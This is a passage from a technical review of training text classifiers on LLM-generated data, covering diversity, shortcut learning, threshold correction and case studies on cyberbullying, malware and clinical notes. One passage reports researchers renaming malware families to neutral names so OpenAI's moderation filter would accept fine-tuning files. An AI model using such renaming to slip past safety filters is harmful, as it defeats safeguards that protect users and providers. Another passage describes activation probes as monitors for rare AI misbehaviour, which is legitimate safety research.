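The worst result is about a third below the one from human data. Pletenev and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% and attribute it to a small, repeated vocabulary of insults. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3-32B's most frequent swear word appeared 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 for the most frequent one in the human data. After training on generated text, BART left between 36 and 49 kinds of insult in place, compared with 34 after training on human data.

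The generated insults are repetitive, but this explains the scores poorly. The sets made from film reviews generally contained more different insults than those made from comments, yet they led to much lower scores. Among the five sets made from comments, the number of insults and the joint score were almost unrelated. With the film reviews, preservation of meaning fell most, from 0.634 to between 0.472 and 0.559. Film reviews with added swearing are unlike the test comments, which probably caused most of the largest loss. The smaller loss of 5% to 11%, with sentences from the same collection, is the better estimate of the loss caused by generated insults, and narrow vocabulary is one plausible cause.

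Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, controlled the diversity of generated text for a story-completion task by giving the generator a longer or shorter list of topics, and measured it with distinct-5. They trained three language models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and calculated how well each predicted real stories. The generated stories were more diverse than the real ones. But when they replaced real stories with generated ones in a set of 20,000, predictions got worse as the generated share rose, starting at 10%, the first step.

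Performance also declined gradually when Zhu and colleagues kept 2,000 real stories and added generated ones, even though measured diversity rose, so the loss of real stories may not fully explain the earlier decline. The generated stories differed from the real ones in length, and the measured distance between the two distributions was large, at 2.5 to 3.0. On a question-answering task, where that distance was about 0.01, adding generated examples to a small real set usually helped.

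When the training set contained only generated stories, a longer list of topics improved the predictions, although it also made the stories less similar to real ones. These models always performed worse than those trained on real stories.

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) found a similar pattern with classifiers. Inoshita doubled training sets of 5,000 real texts using 11 methods, on seven tasks, and trained DistilBERT five times on each. One method, EmbSMOTE, adds no new text. It picks a point between the embeddings of two real examples of the same category and adds another copy of the real text nearest to that point, so it resembles duplicating real texts, with more copies for rare categories. Only about 60% of the texts it added were distinct. Yet it beat the six established methods based on language models in 24 of 42 comparisons, tied in 16 and lost in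 two.

Across the methods, the share of unique texts was almost unrelated to macro-F1 (an average correlation of −0.17). The type-token ratio correlated more strongly, at +0.51. However, several generators wrote much longer texts than the real ones, which automatically lowers the ratio, and longer texts were associated with lower scores. So the unnatural length, rather than a narrow vocabulary, may have hurt the classifiers.

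### Machine style as a shortcut

Generated text can also mislead a classifier when most of it belongs to one category. Suppose a team has 1,000 real harmless messages and only 20 real scams, so it generates 1,000 more scams. The rule "machine-written means scam" is right for 99% of this training set, so a classifier can learn that rule and little about what scams look like. It will do very well on test messages drawn from the same mixture, but it will miss real scams and flag harmless messages written with an AI assistant. Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with the category.

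Machine style is easy for a classifier to learn. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies correctly assigned 98.8% of paragraphs to one of seven generators or to human writers, and recognised every human paragraph in the test. A separate test of generated against human text gave an AUROC above 0.9999 for every generator. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compares vocabulary statistics for groups of human writers and several models, and finds significant differences on every measure but one.

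Inoshita's benchmark comes closest to demonstrating the harm. In a task with 28 emotions, some categories had as few as three real examples among 5,000. One method gave Llama 3.1 only the name of an emotion and asked it for new texts. It spread these texts more evenly over the categories, so the rarest ones must have consisted mostly of generated text. The resulting classifier recognised no real examples of the six rarest emotions in any of five runs. Inoshita argues that the generator missed the real meaning of these categories. A classifier that relied on a shortcut, such as length, would fail in the same way, because the generated texts were two to four times as long as real ones and formed tight clusters away from them. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, and methods that only reused or lightly edited the few real examples also failed on these emotions.

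Claim detection is the task of picking out sentences that make a checkable claim. A cleaner experiment on this task would train one classifier on generated claims and real non-claims, and another on data with the same share of generated text in both categories. Testing both on real sentences would show how much the imbalance harms the classifier. Existing work on claims suggests that this imbalance could be a problem but doesn't measure it this way. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) argues that machine style doesn't indicate whether a text is true once honest writers also use language models, and it introduces a test in which a language model helps write both the true and the false statements.

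Some studies have checked for particular shortcuts and found little sign of them. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses Claude to write both true and false claims about books, which removes machine style as a clue. Without access to the book, even fine-tuned models judged the claims only slightly better than chance, so the wording alone revealed little about the answers. In the patent study, Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that 79% to 91% of generated texts contained the name of a label, compared with 50% of real patents. When they masked the names and retrained the classifier, it kept most of its improvement.

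A team can take the same precaution by generating examples for every category in similar proportions. Changing the style afterwards is less reliable. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, rewriting passages in a different style cut the accuracy of identifying the generator from 98.7% to 29.0%. But even when the generator can no longer be identified, the text may still be easy to distinguish from human writing.

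### What the remedies do for classifiers

The best-known remedy is to vary the prompt. Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 suggest attributes, such as subtopic, length, style and location, and then combined their values at random in each request. They also removed subtopics that could belong to more than one category. BERT's accuracy on real texts, after training on equal numbers of examples, was as follows:

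| Texts | Simple prompt | Varied attributes | Varied attributes, ambiguous ones removed | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 75.5 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit | 53.5 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| StackExchange | 42.9 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

The full method gained 6 to 10 points. On Amazon reviews, half of the gain came from removing ambiguous subtopics, which makes labels more reliable but does not increase variety. A large gap from real data remained on three of the four collections. Raising the temperature of the simple prompt did not help significantly.

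A more recent method asks for many examples at once, so that the generator can see what it has already written. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, compared one example per request with 20. GPT-4.1 nano wrote 500 software requirements per label for each of four tasks, and BERT trained on them alone. The prompts already varied several attributes, so any gain came on top of that remedy. Average similarity between texts fell by 22% to 28%, and F1 rose on every task:

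| Task | One per request | Twenty per request |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | 0.325 | 0.763 |
| Quality requirements | 0.430 | 0.590 |
| Functional requirements | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Types of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 |

This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, and it requires no extra resources. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also had a language model rewrite the prompts to maximise embedding distance. This made the wording more varied every time, but it helped the classifier on only some tasks. Optimising a diversity score can therefore produce a worse classifier.

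Using real examples can make generated text both more varied and more like real text. Across Li and colleagues' ten tasks, including them in the prompt more than halved the performance loss from using generated text. Inoshita's results are less consistent. Paraphrasing real texts gave a higher macro-F1 than generating from the category name on a task with 13 emotions (0.557 versus 0.522), but a slightly lower one on a task with six (0.823 versus 0.832).

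Developers can also fine-tune the generator on real text. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. For example, if people spread their answers evenly over four options, two answers match 25% of the time. A model that gives one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has a rate of 52%, so its ratio is about 2.1. On survey questions, three of four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming tasks, some models gave more varied answers than people did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence between human and model answers, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also show about as much variety as people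 do.

*ToxiLab* (2024) tests how fine-tuning the generating model affects a small classifier of harmful content. Models that were only prompted wrote blunt, repetitive toxic text. Mistral, an open model, was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples from a mixture of harmful and harmless texts. Its output then raised the classifier's F1 for sexual content from 0.534 to 0.835. For hate speech, F1 rose from 0.608 to 0.672 with that mixture but fell below 0.6 when Mistral was trained on hate speech data alone. A team short of real data may not have 6,000 suitable examples for fine-tuning.

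The evidence for using several generators is weaker. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on combined text from GPT-4, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 did better than those trained on text from any one of them. But the combined set was three times as large, so the extra data may explain the gain.

The effect of filtering out near-duplicates has also not been tested in isolation. One method in Inoshita's benchmark, CIEGAD, rejects a generated text if its embedding is too similar to another text's, and has a language model judge the quality of the rest. It never significantly beat EmbSMOTE, which adds exact copies of real texts. With 1,000 or fewer real examples of the 13 emotions, CIEGAD scored slightly higher, but by less than the variation between runs. Changing its generator from Llama 3.1 to the newer Qwen3, also with 8 billion parameters, raised macro-F1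 on the 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, which is not significantly different from the 0.292 from reusing real texts.

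## How generated data shifts false positives and false negatives

Developers often generate data because positives, such as scam messages, are rare, and many generate enough to balance the two categories. Balancing changes which mistakes the classifier makes, even if every generated message perfectly imitates a real one. During training, a classifier learns how common scams are as well as what they look like, and a balanced training set implies that half of all messages are scams.

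### The share of positives in the training set

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. It is simplest to state in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a message x,

odds that x is a scam = [P(x | scam) / P(x | harmless)] × [b / (1 − b)],

where b is the base rate. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such a message occurs among scams and among harmless messages. The second is the odds that a message is a scam before anyone has read it. If 5% of real messages are scams, these odds are 5/95, or 1/19. In a training set with equal numbers of scams and harmless messages, they are 1. A classifier that learns this training set perfectly will therefore give every real message odds that are 19 times too high.

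For example, a message with a true 10% chance of being a scam has odds of 1/9. The classifier gives it odds of 19/9, which corresponds to a score of 19/28, or 68%.

| True chance of being a scam | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% |

With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags every message that has more than a 5% chance of being a scam. It catches more scams than a classifier trained on the natural mix but also has a higher false positive rate. The opposite happens if the training set has too few positives.

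Both the score and the threshold are easy to correct. Let k be the odds of a positive in the training set divided by the odds in real text, which is 19 here. If the classifier gives a score s, the corrected probability is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

Alternatively, the team can leave the scores alone and move the threshold. To flag messages whose true probability is at least t, it should set the threshold at

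kt / (kt + 1 − t).

For t = 0.5, this gives 0.95. A service that considers a missed scam nine times as harmful as a false alarm should flag messages whose true chance of being a scam is at least 10%, so its threshold on the uncorrected scores should be 0.68. A threshold of 0.10 on those scores would flag messages with a true chance as low as 0.6%.

The correction multiplies every message's odds by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. AUROC and the recall achievable at any given false positive rate therefore stay the same. In this idealised case, balancing the training set has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which requires no new data or retraining. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a medical study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), which found that enlarging the rare category made logistic regression's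 risk estimates much less accurate without improving its ability to separate patients in that category from the rest. Moving the threshold instead often gave similar error rates.

The formula needs an estimate of the base rate, which a team can get by labelling a random sample of real messages. With 400 messages and a true base rate of 5%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The formula also assumes the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix, but neural networks are often overconfident. A team with enough real labelled messages should use those to choose the threshold instead. The formula is most useful when labelled positives are too scarce for this, or when the base rate changes after training.

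### Errors that the correction does not repair

The correction changes only the second factor in Bayes' rule. It assumes that the scams and harmless messages in the training set each resemble real ones, and that the labels are right. If either assumption is false, the likelihood ratio is wrong too, usually by different amounts for different messages.

A narrow set of generated positives causes false negatives. Suppose that fake job offers make up 20% of real scams but only 1% of the generated ones. The likelihood ratio for a job offer is then 20 times too low. Even after the correction for class mix, a job offer with a true 50% chance of being a scam gets a score of about 5%. Lowering the threshold to 4% would catch it but also flag every other message that scores above 4%, including many harmless ones.

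False positives increase when the training set lacks near-misses, meaning harmless messages that look like scams. Real bank alerts and parcel notices also mention payments, ask for quick action and contain links. If such messages make up 4% of real harmless messages but only 0.2% of those in the training set, the classifier overestimates their odds of being scams by a factor of 20. A bank alert with a true 5% chance of being a scam then scores 51%. This shortage can easily arise when a generator asked for "a harmless message" returns chats about dinner plans. A classifier trained on these can separate the categories by whether a message mentions money.

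One-sided label errors shift the classifier's decision boundary in one direction. If a labelling model labels 30% of scams as harmless and every harmless message correctly, a message with probability p of being a scam receives the label "scam" with probability 0.7p. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the message only if p is above 71%. If the labelling model instead labels 10% of harmless messages as scams and every scam correctly, the probability of a "scam" label is p + 0.1(1 − p), and the classifier flags any message with p above 44%.

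Unlike the class-mix formula, a threshold chosen on real messages with checked labels corrects both errors, provided that the labelling model's mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of message. Such mistakes don't change how the classifier ranks the messages. If the labelling model misses one particular kind of scam, no single threshold can correct the resulting errors.

These effects can also occur together. A classifier trained on blatant scams and unrelated small talk may miss subtle scams and flag genuine bank alerts, giving it higher false negative and false positive rates than a classifier trained on real data.

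### Cyberbullying messages from three generators

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) tested generated data for detecting bullying among children, a task where positives are especially hard to collect. Much bullying happens in closed groups, and collecting children's messages requires parental consent. Their industry partner wanted software that detects bullying on children's phones and alerts parents. A small model was preferable because it had to run on the phone.

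The real data came from a role-play exercise in which pupils in WhatsApp groups of about ten played bullies, a victim and their supporters. Each group started from one of four situations, such as a shy boy inviting his class to a ballet performance. Experts labelled the messages. The English version has 2,192 messages, 30% of them harmful. Kazemi and colleagues used 1,314 for training, 439 for validation and 439 for testing.

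They gave the same four situations to Llama (mostly version 3.3 70B), GPT-4o and Grok 2, and asked for realistic conversations of at least 100 messages between 11 pupils. The prompt told the models to use profanity and strong language but did not specify the share of harmful messages, so the class mix may have differed between the three data sets.

Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT on each data set at least 50 times and tested it on the real messages. In a second experiment, they kept the real training messages and had the same three models label them. They report accuracy and macro-F1. Since the test set has 133 harmful and 306 harmless messages, these two figures are enough to calculate the approximate recall and false positive rate:

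| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall (approx.) | False positive rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages, human labels | 81.5% | 77.0% | 62% | 10% |
| Llama messages | 73.4% | 63.3% | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-4o messages | 70.2% | 45.1% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok messages | 52.2% | 51.6% | 68% | 55% |
| Real messages, Llama labels | 79.1% | 73.5% | 55% | 10% |
| Real messages, GPT-4o labels | 77.9% | 70.2% | 45% | 8% |
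| Real messages, Grok labels | 75.2% | 72.1% | 69% | 22% |

The last two columns are approximate because accuracy and macro-F1 are averages over many runs. They are least certain for Grok's messages, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across runs.

The classifier trained on GPT-4o's messages had an accuracy of 70.2%, only slightly above the 69.7% that a program would score by always answering "harmless". On the validation set, which has the same proportions, the classifier averaged 69.7%. Its macro-F1 was 45.1%, compared with 41.1% for always answering "harmless", which confirms that it had learned very little. A macro-F1 of 45.1% corresponds to catching about six of the 133 harmful messages in the test set. These figures are from the April 2025 version of the paper, which Kazemi and colleagues published at the RANLP conference that September.

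The classifier trained on Grok's messages made the opposite mistake and flagged more than half of the harmless messages. Its accuracy was 18 points lower than that of the GPT-trained classifier, but its macro-F1 was higher. Neither would be usable in software meant to alert parents, because the GPT-trained classifier would miss nearly all the bullying and the Grok-trained one would raise frequent false alarms.

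Differences in the share of harmful messages in the training data could have made one classifier flag too few messages and the other too many. If only 10% of a generator's messages were harmful, compared with 30% of real ones, a classifier trained on them would underestimate every message's odds of being harmful by a factor of 3.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag only messages whose true chance of being harmful was above 79%. If 60% of the generator's messages were harmful, the classifier would overestimate the odds by a factor of 3.5 and flag any message with a true chance above 22%.

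But class mix is probably not the main cause. Kazemi and colleagues also trained classifiers after repeating examples of the rarer category until both categories were the same size. According to the formula, a classifier trained on a balanced set should flag any message with a true chance of being bullying above 30%, and therefore catch more bullying than the classifier trained on real data. With GPT-4o's messages, macro-F1 rose only to 53.6%, which corresponds to a recall of about 15%. With Grok's, accuracy rose by about one point. Repetition has a weaker effect than the formula predicts, because a network that already fits a message learns little from seeing it again. Still, such a small improvement suggests that the generated messages or their labels also differed from the real ones.

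Llama's data supports the same conclusion. The classifier trained on it had about the same false positive rate as the one trained on real messages, but its recall was 35%, compared with 62%. Changing the threshold would not close this gap. One likely cause is the limited range of harmful messages in the synthetic data. Classifiers often scored over 90% on synthetic validation messages but usually below 83% on real ones, which Kazemi and colleagues take as a sign that the synthetic messages were less diverse.

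The definition of harm may also have differed between the experts' labels and the generated ones. The experts' guidelines list messages defending the victim among the categories related to cyberbullying. The prompt for generating conversations did not include these guidelines, so the generators may have labelled many such messages harmless.

The second experiment isolates the effect of the labels, since all the training messages were real. The classifier missed more bullying when trained on GPT-4o's labels and flagged more harmless messages when trained on Grok's. Apparently, GPT-4o was less likely than the experts to label a message harmful, and Grok was more likely. When used directly as a classifier, GPT-4o matched the experts' labels more often than Llama did (83.1% compared with 80.4%), but training on Llama's labels produced a better classifier. A labelling model's overall accuracy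 does not show how its mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives.

Kazemi and colleagues also tested whether more generated data would help. They increased each synthetic set in steps, up to twice the size of the real one:

| Size relative to the real data | Llama | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| 120% | 74.5% | 70.3% | 52.9% |
| 160% | 75.3% | 70.3% | 53.5% |
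| 200% | 75.8% | 70.4% | 54.2% |

Doubling Llama's data raised accuracy by 2.4 points, or about ten more correct decisions on the 439 test messages. The standard deviation between runs was 2 to 3 points, so a team that trained only one classifier on each set could easily see no gain or a much larger one. Averaging over at least 50 runs removes most of this noise, but not the uncertainty from using one small test set. An accuracy of 75% on a test set this size has a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for the difference should be smaller because both classifiers were tested on the same messages, but a difference of ten messages is weak evidence that the gain would be the same elsewhere.

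Real messages were far more useful than Llama messages. Training on a fifth of the real messages gave 73.7% accuracy, about the same as the full-sized Llama set, and training on half of them gave 79.4%, better than twice as many Llama messages. Including every real message twice gave 81.7%, compared with 81.5% for a single copy, so extra training on the same text hardly mattered here. This suggests that the gain from more Llama messages came from their content.

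### Generating only the rare positives

Kazemi and colleagues replaced whole training sets with generated data, but when positives are rare, a team usually has plenty of real negatives and needs to generate only positives. The real negatives include near-misses, which generated negatives can lack, but the generated positives may still be too narrow. Machine style also matches the positive label perfectly in such a training set, so the classifier may learn to detect that style instead of the content that makes a text positive.

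Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, used this approach for malicious phone apps. They represented each app as a record of 387 numbers rather than as prose, including how often it made particular system calls and how many permissions it requested. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 50 records from each of two malware families, BankBot (which steals banking passwords) and Locker (which locks the phone for ransom), and on 150 from a third, Airpush. OpenAI's moderation filter rejected the training files because of words such as "malware", so they gave the families neutral names such as "FinTech". The fine-tuned model then generated 392 BankBot records and 301 Locker records.

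The researchers trained five types of classifier on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. Training on real data gave almost perfect detection. Adding generated malware slightly reduced performance, and training on generated malware alone gave mixed results that depended on the malware family and how the generator had been fine-tuned. Generated records had little room to improve detection that was already almost perfect, so the experiment is a poor test of whether they would help when detection is difficult. It also shows that results for one kind of positive may not carry over to another, even with the same generator.

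Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a much more severe shortage. They wanted to know whether a monitor could learn to detect rare misbehaviour by AI systems from a handful of cases, and used spam as one of their test tasks. Their classifiers were probes, small models that classify a text using the internal numbers a language model, here Gemma-2-9b, computes while processing it. The probes had between one and ten real spam emails to learn from, and GPT-4o mini wrote more.

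They measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the share of spam that scores above a threshold set so that only 1% of the harmless test emails lie above it. Two classifiers compared this way produce the same number of false alarms, so the better one is the one that catches more spam. The measure also removes the effect of class mix, because multiplying every email's odds of being spam by the same number doesn't change the emails' order. It therefore shows whether generated positives improve the separation between spam and harmless email.

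For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised recall by 0.104 on average and AUROC by 0.026. This was about as good as doubling the number of real spam emails. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 500 scams, this gain in recall would mean catching 52 more scams with the same 95 false alarms.

Averaged across all 13 types of probe, tripling the number of positives worked best. Increasing it to 10 or 20 times the original number made the probes worse, especially those that started with very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to overfit to the generator's style. They had included all the earlier emails in each prompt, asked for new ones with a different structure and rejected exact duplicates, but some of the generated emails were still very similar.

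The right amount of generated data depends on the classifier as well as the generator. One type of probe averages the internal numbers of all positives and of all negatives, then checks which average a new email is closer to. It got much worse with more generated emails, probably because 19 similar generated emails for each real one pull the average towards themselves. Another type first selects the internal features that differ most between the categories, and it kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number of emails.

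Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested whether to balance the training set by discarding real negatives. With one to ten positives, the five best probes had an average recall 0.093 higher when trained with all 1,750 harmless emails than when trained with only as many harmless emails as spam. Discarding real negatives to balance the set can therefore lower recall. But the benefit of keeping them did not clearly carry over to a test on text-message spam, where recall was 0.031 lower with the full set of negatives. Generating three to five times as many positives did tend to help on the text messages.

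Setting a threshold at a 1% false positive rate requires many real negatives. If a team uses 100 held-out harmless messages, only one lies above the threshold, and the rate in use could easily be 0.3% or 3%. With 1,000 messages, ten lie above it, and the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. Real negatives are usually easy to collect, so even a team with few positives can do this.

### How many generated positives to add

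Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, analyse mathematically when adding synthetic positives helps. They assume that both categories matter equally, whatever their real frequencies, so the goal is to minimise the average of the penalty on real positives and the penalty on real negatives. Call this the balanced penalty. A training set with n₀ real negatives, n₁ real positives and m synthetic positives instead minimises

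balanced penalty + (q₀ − ½)φ + q_s ψ.

Here q₀ is the share of negatives in the training set and q_s is the share of synthetic positives. The quantity φ is the average penalty on real negatives minus the average penalty on real positives, and ψ is the average penalty on synthetic positives minus the average penalty on real positives. The second term is therefore the error from class imbalance, and the third is the error from an imperfect generator. Training follows the slope of the penalty, so φ and ψ affect it through how they change with the classifier's parameters.

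The usual rule is to add n₀ − n₁ positives, which makes the categories equal. This removes the imbalance term but leaves the generator's error, and a different number can sometimes make the two terms cancel. Suppose that near the best classifier the slope of ψ is r times the slope of φ, with r below one half. Setting the sum of the two terms' slopes to zero gives

m = (n₀ − n₁) / (1 − 2r).

With 950 harmless messages and 50 scams, balancing the classes requires 900 generated scams. This is also the best number if r = 0. The best number is 3,600 if r = 3/8 and 450 if r = −1/2.

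Ma and Zhang illustrate the case r = 3/8 with points on a plane. Negatives scatter around the origin, real positives around a point one unit away, and synthetic positives around the point halfway between. The synthetic positives are like generated scam messages that too closely resemble harmless ones. As the data grows, the classifier approaches the best possible one with four times the balancing amount of synthetic positives, but not with the balancing amount itself.

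This cancellation is possible only when the generator's error lies along the difference between the two categories. In a second example, the synthetic positives are the right distance from the negatives in one direction but are also displaced sideways. No number of them can correct this, and the error persists as long as they remain a fixed share of the training set. A feature of machine style unrelated to whether a message is a scam, such as unusually good punctuation, could have this effect.

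Synthetic positives can also be useless even when the categories are very unequal in size. If the slope of φ is zero at the best classifier, the two categories already influence its parameters equally, so the imbalance does no harm. Adding synthetic positives then adds only the generator's error. Ma and Zhang simulated this case with 2,000 negatives and 100 positives. A perfect generator, which drew from the true distribution, improved the classifier. Realistic generators did not, and most made it worse as more synthetic positives were added, including one whose only error was in the average position of the positives.

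A team cannot observe φ and ψ exactly, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts of synthetic data around the balancing number and choosing the one with the lowest balanced penalty on held-out real data. They tested this on predictions of death, sepsis and septic shock from hospital measurements such as heart rate, using simple generators that interpolate or slightly alter real records. The best amount was above or below the balancing number depending on the outcome and the generator, and their procedure came close to the best result each time. Training without synthetic data gave much worse results, but part of this gap reflects the class mix, and correcting the scores could probably have closed that part.

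The choice of goal strongly affects these recommendations. Like balanced accuracy, the balanced penalty gives a missed scam far more weight than a false alarm when scams are rare. Ma and Zhang's results also apply to other weights. If w is the weight on negatives, the number of synthetic positives that gives the training set the desired mix is

m = n₀(1 − w)/w − n₁.

With 950 harmless messages and 50 scams, setting w = 0.95 counts every message equally and gives m = 0. A team that wants the fewest total errors therefore already has the right class mix and needs generated scams only if they add new content.

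### Estimating the generator's error from negatives

Lyu and colleagues try to remove the generator's error rather than offset it. They don't have enough real positives to measure that error directly by comparing them with synthetic ones. Instead, they measure the generator's error on negatives, which are plentiful, and assume that it errs in the same way on positives.

With 50 scams and 950 harmless messages, the procedure would work as follows:

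1. Generate about 900 scams from the 50 real ones.
2. Choose 50 harmless messages at random and generate about 900 more from them with the same method.
3. Compute the classifier's average penalty on the other 900 real harmless messages, and subtract its average penalty on the generated harmless messages.
4. Add this difference to the average penalty on the generated scams, and train the classifier to minimise the corrected total.

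Step 2 uses only 50 harmless messages so that the generator has as few examples to work from as it does with scams. The difference in step 3 depends on the classifier's parameters, so the training program has to recompute it as they change. If generated harmless messages are easier to classify than real ones, the correction raises the penalty for parameters that rely on this, which discourages the classifier from doing the same with scams.

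The method depends on the two errors being similar. More precisely, Lyu and colleagues assume that some transformation approximately maps the distribution of real negatives to that of real positives, and that roughly the same transformation maps synthetic negatives to synthetic positives. This is plausible for their simple generators, which interpolate between records or add noise to them. It is less plausible for a language model trained to avoid harmful content, which might write natural bank alerts but unusually mild threats. Its error on the alerts would then be a poor estimate of its error on the threats. Lyu and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on images of handwritten digits, where it improved predictions. It would need testing on text from language models before a team relied on it.

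### Whether errors shift in a general direction

Generated data did not shift errors in a consistent direction in these experiments. GPT-4o and Grok generated messages from the same prompt, but the classifier trained on GPT-4o's messages missed almost all the bullying, while the one trained on Grok's flagged more than half of the harmless messages. Machine labels mainly reduced precision in the studies by Kurniawan and colleagues and by Horych and colleagues, but GPT-4o's labels for bullying mainly reduced recall.

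If a team generates enough scam messages to make that rare category as large as the common one and keeps its old threshold, the classifier will probably flag more messages, both scams and legitimate ones. If the generated scams also lack variety, it will continue to miss the kinds they leave out. An overall recall figure may hide this gap, even when the missed scams are important.

A team can separate these effects with a set of real labelled messages. It should first compare the new classifier with the old one at the same false positive rate. If their recall is equal, the generated data has only moved the threshold, which the team could have done without it. If recall differs, the team should count the misses by type of scam and the false alarms by type of harmless message. If the misses are concentrated in one type of scam, the team needs more real examples of that type. If bank alerts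 cause false alarms, it should add real bank alerts to the negatives.

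## Results from hospital records and deployed content filters

Many benchmark experiments test a classifier on real texts from the same collection as the real training texts. In deployment, the documents are longer and come from different writers, and the target class is usually much rarer. Hospital studies reproduce some of these conditions by testing classifiers on stored patient records. IBM and Anthropic have reported on filters that ran on live traffic, where the true labels are mostly unknown.

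### Parole and probation in clinical notes

Patients on parole (supervised early release from prison) or probation (supervision instead of prison) tend to have more illness and less access to care. US Department of Veterans Affairs records have no field for either status, so it appears only in clinicians' free-text notes. In *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to find it without training on any real notes.

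GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,014 excerpts and labelled each with the type of supervision, whether the text affirmed or denied it, and whether it was past, current or future. The researchers removed near-copies and had GPT-4.1 independently label the remaining 8,266. They kept the 7,579 excerpts on which the two models agreed about both the type of supervision and whether the text affirmed or denied it. Two experts checked 1,517 of these and agreed with the generated labels about 90% of the time.

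The real test set had 293 notes, of which 92 mentioned parole, 84 mentioned probation, and 117 mentioned neither or were unclear. These notes averaged 729 words, while the synthetic excerpts averaged 15. To reduce this difference in length, the researchers split each real note into overlapping passages of three sentences, about 18 per note, and combined the predictions. Precision and recall in the table are averages over the three categories, and all figures are percentages.

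| System | F1 on synthetic text | Precision on real notes | Recall on real notes | F1 on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 60.7 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 30 synthetic examples in prompt | 90.3 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on synthetic text | 96.1 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Logistic regression, trained on synthetic text | 89.9 | 70.0 | 62.8 | 55.7 |
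| Clinical RoBERTa, trained on synthetic text | 96.0 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Clinical RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with extra pre-training on medical text, saw its score fall from 96% on the synthetic test to 30% on real notes. Its recall on real notes was barely above the 33.3% it would get by giving every note the same label. The synthetic test scores did not predict this drop, because the fine-tuned Llama model scored almost the same on that test and lost only 15 points on real notes.

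Mitra and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models are more sensitive to patterns peculiar to synthetic text. The difference in format may also explain part of the failure. The synthetic excerpts are about legal supervision, whereas most passages in a medical note are about symptoms, drugs or appointments, so the training set gave the classifier few examples of irrelevant text. Small error rates also add up over a long note. If one flagged passage is enough to label the whole note, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant passages will mislabel about 60% of notes that contain 18 irrelevant passages. Adding ordinary medical passages to the training set would test whether the difference in format contributed to the failure.

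The synthetic excerpts were most useful as examples in a prompt, where 30 of them raised the large Llama model's F1 by 7 points, largely by reducing false positives. When the model also reasoned step by step, its precision for probation rose from 68.9% to 84.0%. Using 60 examples worked slightly worse than 30. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on all the excerpts instead of half raised its F1 from 62.1% to 81.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2 points. Neither comparison held the amount of training constant, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

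The keyword rules, which mostly match the words "parole" and "probation", came within 4 points of the fine-tuned Llama model. The test set favoured the rules because the researchers had found at least half of its notes by searching for those same words. They also left out notes that explicitly rule out parole or probation, although such notes make up a quarter of the synthetic set. About 60% of the test notes were positive, far more than in ordinary hospital records, so every system's precision would probably be lower in practice. No model was trained on real notes, so the study can't measure how much performance was lost by training on synthetic data.

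### Moving a classifier between hospitals

In an earlier study, *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect signs of homelessness, food insecurity and domestic violence in clinical notes, then tested them on notes from another hospital. For each topic, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 sentences describing the problem and others denying it. The researchers inserted the positive sentences into 100 of 790 real clinical notes and the denials into another 40, and left the other 650 unchanged. They trained RoBERTa on three quarters of the 790 notes.

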